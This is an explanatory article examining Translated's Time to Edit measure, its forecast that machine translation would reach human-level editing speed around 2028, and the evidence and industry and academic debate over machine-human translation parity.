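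Choosing top translators probably reduces the measured gain. In the 2012 test, machine suggestions saved translators an average of 27% of their time, with the largest gains among the slower ones. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, also found that gains were four times larger for lower-skilled workers in an experiment with 300 professional translators and 13 language models. Merali varied the model in a planned experiment, which Translated's production records cannot reproduce. Translators worked 12.3% faster with a model trained with ten times as much computing power. This is good evidence that better engines save time, but it does not show how much of the decline in Translated's Time to Edit they caused.

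Translated considers two other explanations for the decline in Time to Edit, better tools and lower standards, and judges both negligible. It argues that improvements to Matecat save much less time than the average Time to Edit, and that the time translators spend on perfect translations has stayed stable. If a smoother interface or general haste explained the decline, that time should have fallen too. This is a good argument, though Translated gives no figures for it. It also doesn't rule out that a tool could speed up corrections, for instance by finding the right term, without making anyone read faster.

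Other studies give mixed evidence on how much translation software affects editing time. Federico and colleagues estimated that the way translators arrange and operate their software can change the time by half a second per segment, which is negligible beside the decline Translated recorded, equivalent to 30 seconds on a 20-word segment. But in Sarti and colleagues' study, highlighting possible errors had much larger effects. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights worked up to twice as slowly with them on biomedical texts, and the same proportion worked up to three times as fast on social media posts. These effects partly offset each other, so a new feature could change Translated's average if the mix of texts also changed.

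Translated says that the number of errors per thousand words in its delivered translations has not changed significantly. Sarti and colleagues likewise found no clear link between a translator's speed and how much the editing improved the text. They also planted 13 serious mistakes in their texts, such as reversed numbers and added negations, and translators without highlights corrected fewer of them than those with highlights. Time to Edit does not account for missed errors, so a translator who overlooks an incorrect "16 mm" and fixes a comma in the same sentence can still record a very low time.

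Translated could test most of these explanations with data it already has. It could follow the same translators from year to year, compare similar texts, and give old and new engines to matched groups of translators.

### What outsiders can check

Translated has released neither its raw data nor a full method paper. Its December 2022 press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, directs readers to a "full report", which is the company web page that describes the filters and shows the chart. The page does not break the results down by year, language, engine or type of text, and it gives no margins of error. DivEMT and QE4PE, by contrast, published their editing logs.

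Translated still promotes the measure. *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* claims a linear decline "for over a decade", which would extend the trend past 2022. But *Introducing Lara 3*, the company's launch announcement from July 2026, relied on blind human evaluations and gave no editing times.

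## The forecast of human-level translation by about 2028, and its reception

Marco Trombetti previewed the editing times in September 2022, in the opening keynote at a conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas. Translated published its chart that December. The company extended the nearly straight line to one second per word, the time it believes a top professional needs to check a colleague's translation when it requires no changes.

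The forecast date varied by source. Translated wrote "in about six years" in its press release, which means late 2028, but only "within the next several years" in the report itself. MultiLingual gave 2027 or 2028. Silvio Gulizia, Translated's head of content, gave a range of 2027 to 2029 in an interview for Andrew Warner's *The Great Gap*, a 2023 MultiLingual feature. Trombetti told TNW that the forecast applied to "the top 10 languages in a context of average complexity", that a few languages and domains had already reached human-level quality, and that some rare ones might never do so.

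### A line or a curve

From 2015 to 2022, the average time to edit fell from about 3.5 seconds per word to about 2, or 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, it would take another 4.7 years to reach one second, around the start of 2027, which is earlier than the company's forecast of about 2028. Rounding could explain the difference. If the 2022 average was 2.2 seconds, the decline was slightly slower, and the average would reach one second in mid-2028.

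No straight line of this kind can last, since this one would reach zero in about 2031. It has to flatten somewhere, and the forecast assumes that it stays straight all the way to one second. Suppose instead that the excess over one second shrinks by the same proportion every year. The excess was 2.5 seconds in 2015 and 1 second in 2022, so it shrank to 0.4 of its size in seven years, or by about 12% a year:

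Time to Edit = 1 + 2.5 × 0.4^(t/7), where t is the number of years since 2015

| Year | Straight line (seconds per word) | Shrinking excess (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2028 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | below zero | 1.1 |

The curve starts and ends at the same measured values as the line, but it doesn't fall to 1.1 seconds until around 2040 and never quite reaches one second. Between 2015 and 2022 it stays within 0.17 seconds of the line. MultiLingual's figure for 2017, "around three seconds", fits both.

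Translated's chart has more points than these, and the company called the trend "surprisingly linear". An average over so many edits might well show a bend of 0.17 seconds. But a modest change in the texts or the translators could produce or hide a bend of that size, so the past data are weak evidence about where the decline will level off. The exclusion of unedited segments also suggests that it will level off above one second.

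### Exponentially growing resources

Translated's researchers had expected progress to slow near the target, according to TNW. To explain why it hadn't slowed, Translated offered an "initial hypothesis" that each further unit of progress takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that the resources have grown exponentially too. If Time to Edit = a − b × log R, and the resources R multiply by a constant factor each year, then log R rises by a constant amount each year and Time to Edit falls in a straight line.

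The company named three resources. Computing power doubles every two years, so it grows 11-fold in seven. OpenAI estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for training 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The number of words translated grows much more slowly, by 6.2% a year according to the research firm Nimdzi Insights, or 1.5-fold in seven years.

These trends cover whole industries, though, and Translated published no record of what went into the engines its translators used. In the early years those engines were Google's, so Translated did not deploy the resources itself.

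The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in resources saves the same number of seconds, which is only one possibility. If each increase instead removes the same share of the remaining excess, the same growth in resources produces the curve that reaches 1.1 seconds in 2040. Merali's experiment gives some reason to expect diminishing savings, because Merali expressed the benefit of ten times more computing power as a percentage, 12.3%. That is 0.43 seconds when a word takes 3.5 seconds, but 0.25 seconds when it takes 2.

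Resources have kept growing. Translated trained Lara with 1.2 million GPU (graphics processor) hours and planned to use 20 million in 2025, about 17 times as many. If the hypothesis were right and the extra hours had their full effect, editing times should have started to fall faster than the trend line.

The company was also surprised to find no sudden drop in the chart when each new type of engine arrived, first neural networks and later the Transformer. Translated attributes this to translators switching engines when they liked, which spread the effect over time. That is plausible, but the decline would also be smooth if part of it came from something gradual, such as translators getting used to post-editing.

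### Checking time, parity and general intelligence

Translated's announcement ran together three claims that need different evidence.

The data measure how long translators spend checking translations. Even on this point, the company's wording varied. In the report, the standard is a colleague's translation that needs no editing. In the press release, it is the time spent "correcting" a peer's work, and ModernMT's blog refers to colleagues' translations that "may or may not require editing". The difference affects the forecast date. Professionals make mistakes, so correcting their work should take more than one second per word, and a machine could match that time sooner.

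Human parity is a claim about quality. Microsoft's researchers, who announced it for Chinese-English news in 2018, defined it as no statistically significant difference between the scores that people give to machine and human translations. An engine could pass this test and still take translators a long time to edit, for example if its sentences are accurate but ignore a client's style guide. Editing time could also be low for a poor translation, if its errors read so smoothly that translators miss them.

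The third claim concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a person can. Translated wrote in its report that "many AI researchers" believe solving translation is the closest thing to producing AGI, and in its press release that they believe the two are equivalent, but it named none of these researchers. The argument is that translating well requires an accurate model of the world. Even if it does, an engine could reach a Time to Edit of one second per word without being able to do anything other than translate.

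Trombetti's quote for the launch was "All of us understand that we are approaching singularity in AI", and some of the press took it at face value. PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* defined the singularity as the moment when technology starts to replicate itself uncontrollably. It then said Translated had concluded that its AI would match human translators within a decade and that the technological singularity was "likely to follow". The company had made no such prediction. The article ended by doubting that better language models reveal anything about a singularity, but its headline had already merged the two claims.

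### What the industry made of it

Predictions of when machine translation will be perfected have a poor record. Warner recalled that in 1954, after a demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, the researchers predicted that they would perfect translation from Russian within five years. The specialists Warner consulted about Translated's date disagreed about how far off parity with human translators was, partly because they meant different things by "parity".

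Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the German company ENERCON, thought human-level machine translation was a long way off. He argued that neural translations are so fluent that people assume they are correct, but "just because they're readable, does not mean that they are right". No system at the time could read a client's style guide and follow all of it. Kurz also objected to measures designed specifically for machines, including Time to Edit, and wanted clients to judge machine translations by the same standards as human ones.

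Olga Beregovaya, a vice president at the translation company Smartling, believed that parity was very close but that the industry needed to redefine it. The usual tests cover fluency and accuracy, but they barely measure how well machines handle structured content or advertising copy that a translator has to reinvent for another culture. She also expected fields such as pharmaceuticals to keep human reviewers because of liability, however good the machines became.

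Konstantin Dranch, co-founder of the consultancy Custom.MT, said parity was "already here" but "not very evenly distributed". For example, he said machines translate into Romance languages better than many language learners do, while results for Turkish were less impressive. Language learners are a much lower standard than Translated's, which is its own best professionals.

Trombetti agreed that progress would be uneven. He told Warner that English and Spanish might reach human-level quality in 2028, but that languages with little training data, such as Nepali and Swahili, would take far longer. The Ghent study, in which experts found ModernMT's Tigrinya too poor to use, suggests he was right to be cautious. He expected translators to become cultural mediators and to earn more, because each hour of their work would yield many more words. Translated had already reported a 25% average rise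 in translators' pay since it began using machine translation, because it also pays them for the words the machine handles. But if customers pay less per word as editing gets faster, a translator could process twice the text for the same income.

The warmest reception came from Translated itself, whose ModernMT blog called the data "compelling" and the first evidence of its kind to satisfy professional translators. Yet even the blog wrote only that machines "MAY" match professionals within the decade, with the word in capitals.

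Kirti Vashee, Translated's own "language technology evangelist", had been sceptical in *The Unending Quest for Human Parity MT* that parity would arrive by 2029. Vashee complained that most parity claims rest on 100 or 200 sentences, and asked developers to show that at least 90% of a sample of more than 100,000 sentences were accurate and fluent. Translated's 2 billion edits easily exceed that sample size, but they don't show what share of the sentences were accurate.

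### The dispute over human parity

Academic critics have mostly addressed parity claims in general, and the best-known objections predate Translated's forecast. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk re-examined Microsoft's 2018 result with professional translators as judges. When the judges saw single sentences, they had no significant preference for the human or the machine version on accuracy. When they saw whole documents, they strongly preferred the human version. According to Warner, preference for the machine version fell from 50% to 37%. A sentence can be fine by itself but use a different term from the sentence before it. Läubli told Slator that Microsoft had followed standard practice and that the practice had to change.

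Some of this criticism does not apply to Time to Edit, because the checkers are professionals who work through real documents in order and are answerable for the result. But Time to Edit still does not record any inconsistency they overlook.

Poibeau (2022) argued more broadly, in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, that parity results came mainly from short news items, which can be translated literally, and that press coverage left out the qualifications. Poibeau cites a 2019 test on English audit reports and agreements translated into Czech. The machine translations scored as well as the human reference or better on grammar and general clarity, but the best systems' translations of the agreements were "practically useless" because none translated the defined terms consistently. Poibeau also cites the French edition of a deep learning textbook.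 Newspapers reported that a computer had translated it in 12 hours, without mentioning the 200-term dictionary prepared beforehand or the ten weeks of human revision afterwards.

Poibeau concluded that machines had not reached human parity in any language pair. Part of that argument is now out of date because it relied on engines that translate one sentence at a time, and current models process whole documents.

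### From seconds to errors

If the straight line had held, the average Time to Edit in 2026 would be about 1.1 seconds per word, compared with 1.6 on the curve. Translated's logs could show which is closer to the actual average, but no average for any year after 2022 appears to be public. Articles still repeat the old figure as if it were current, such as Okdiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026), which gave "closer to 2 seconds".

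With Lara, Translated began to track its progress by errors per thousand words (EPT) and also changed what it meant by "singularity". Translated's *The world’s most reliable AI translator* lists "reaching language singularity" under 2026, earlier than the original date, and defines it as a standard of quality: matching the top 1% of professional translators in the most widely used language pairs.

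The error counts are hard to compare over time. In the 2022 report, machine output had about 50 errors per thousand words, a top translator's review reduced this to about 10, and a second review reduced it to 5. Two years later, Translated announced that Lara made 2.4. If these figures were on the same scale, Lara's raw output would contain about half as many errors as text that two professionals checked in 2022, and about a twentieth as many as that year's machine output.

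A change in how reviewers count errors is more likely. The 2.4 comes from Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, which used chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. Median and top-1% professionals translated the same texts without machine help, and other professionals marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each version. The design is sensible, but the paper's chart shows a typical machine translation system on an axis that stops at 12 errors, far below the 50 of 2022.

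A second test in the same assessment suggests that the figure of 2.4 errors per thousand words is too favorable. Translated took 300 English sentences from tourism, finance and technology projects and had each system translate them into nine languages. A translation passed if at least two of three professionals found it suitable for professional use. Lara passed 65% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o. At 2.4 errors per thousand words, only about one 20-word sentence in 20 should contain an error, yet the reviewers rejected more than one in three of Lara's translations. The business texts were probably harder, and reviewers may reject a sentence for its style without finding an outright error. Even so, Lara failed about a third of the time on ordinary commercial text, so it is not close to making editing unnecessary.

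In July 2026 Translated repeated the pass-or-fail test for Lara 3, with about 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. Lara 3 came first overall, ahead of Google Translate, DeepL, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, Translated reported that Lara 3 led in all 21 language pairs on business texts, but by October it reported a lead in 20.

Translated has published Lara's output on the public part of the test, so outsiders can inspect it. The comparison still favours Lara in one respect, because the human evaluators came from Translated's own network and may share preferences that Lara 3 was trained to satisfy. The last phase of its training used an automatic judge modelled on how Translated's professional reviewers assess translations. The comparison also included no human translations, so it ranks machine systems against each other but does not show whether any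 of them matches human quality.

### Machines against human translators

The translation consultancy Intento's 2025 report is often cited for its comparison of machine and human translation. *Are you ready for the translation singularity*, a May 2026 article on the rival service MachineTranslation.com, quotes the report as finding the gap between the two "nearly non-existent in most language pairs". According to the article, Intento tested 46 systems in 11 language pairs, and reviewers could not tell the best 14 from human translators on standard text. Those 14 included Lara and models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepL. Many other systems made several errors per text, and Ukrainian remained difficult. MachineTranslation.com sells a tool that combines AI models, so it benefits from such a result, but the finding did not come from Translated.

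Stronger evidence comes from WMT, the annual conference where researchers test translation systems on fresh texts. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) addressed several of the older objections by supplying whole documents, using professional annotators, and picking news, speech and social media texts they expected to be hard for machines. The human translation was in the winning cluster, the group of top entries whose scores were too close to separate reliably, in only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine ranked above it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Dranch, who had called parity unevenly distributed two years earlier, was a co-author.

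This goes well beyond the 2018 claim and came three years before Translated's forecast date. It doesn't show that machines beat the best professionals, because each human entry was a single translation made for the test, and the translator may not have been in the top 1%. Kocmi and colleagues also found that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialised terminology and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Kurz's worry about client requirements largely concerns these kinds of problems, and much of translators' paid work involves them too.

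WMT (2026) planned to have people judge the systems again. An automatic judge entered in that year's evaluation task shows why the conference still pays for human evaluation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked human translations alongside machine translations and offered two possible explanations for how the human entries fared. The judge may score polished work above first drafts, or it may score text that stays close to the structure of the original, as post-edited machine output does, above the freer choices of someone translating from scratch.
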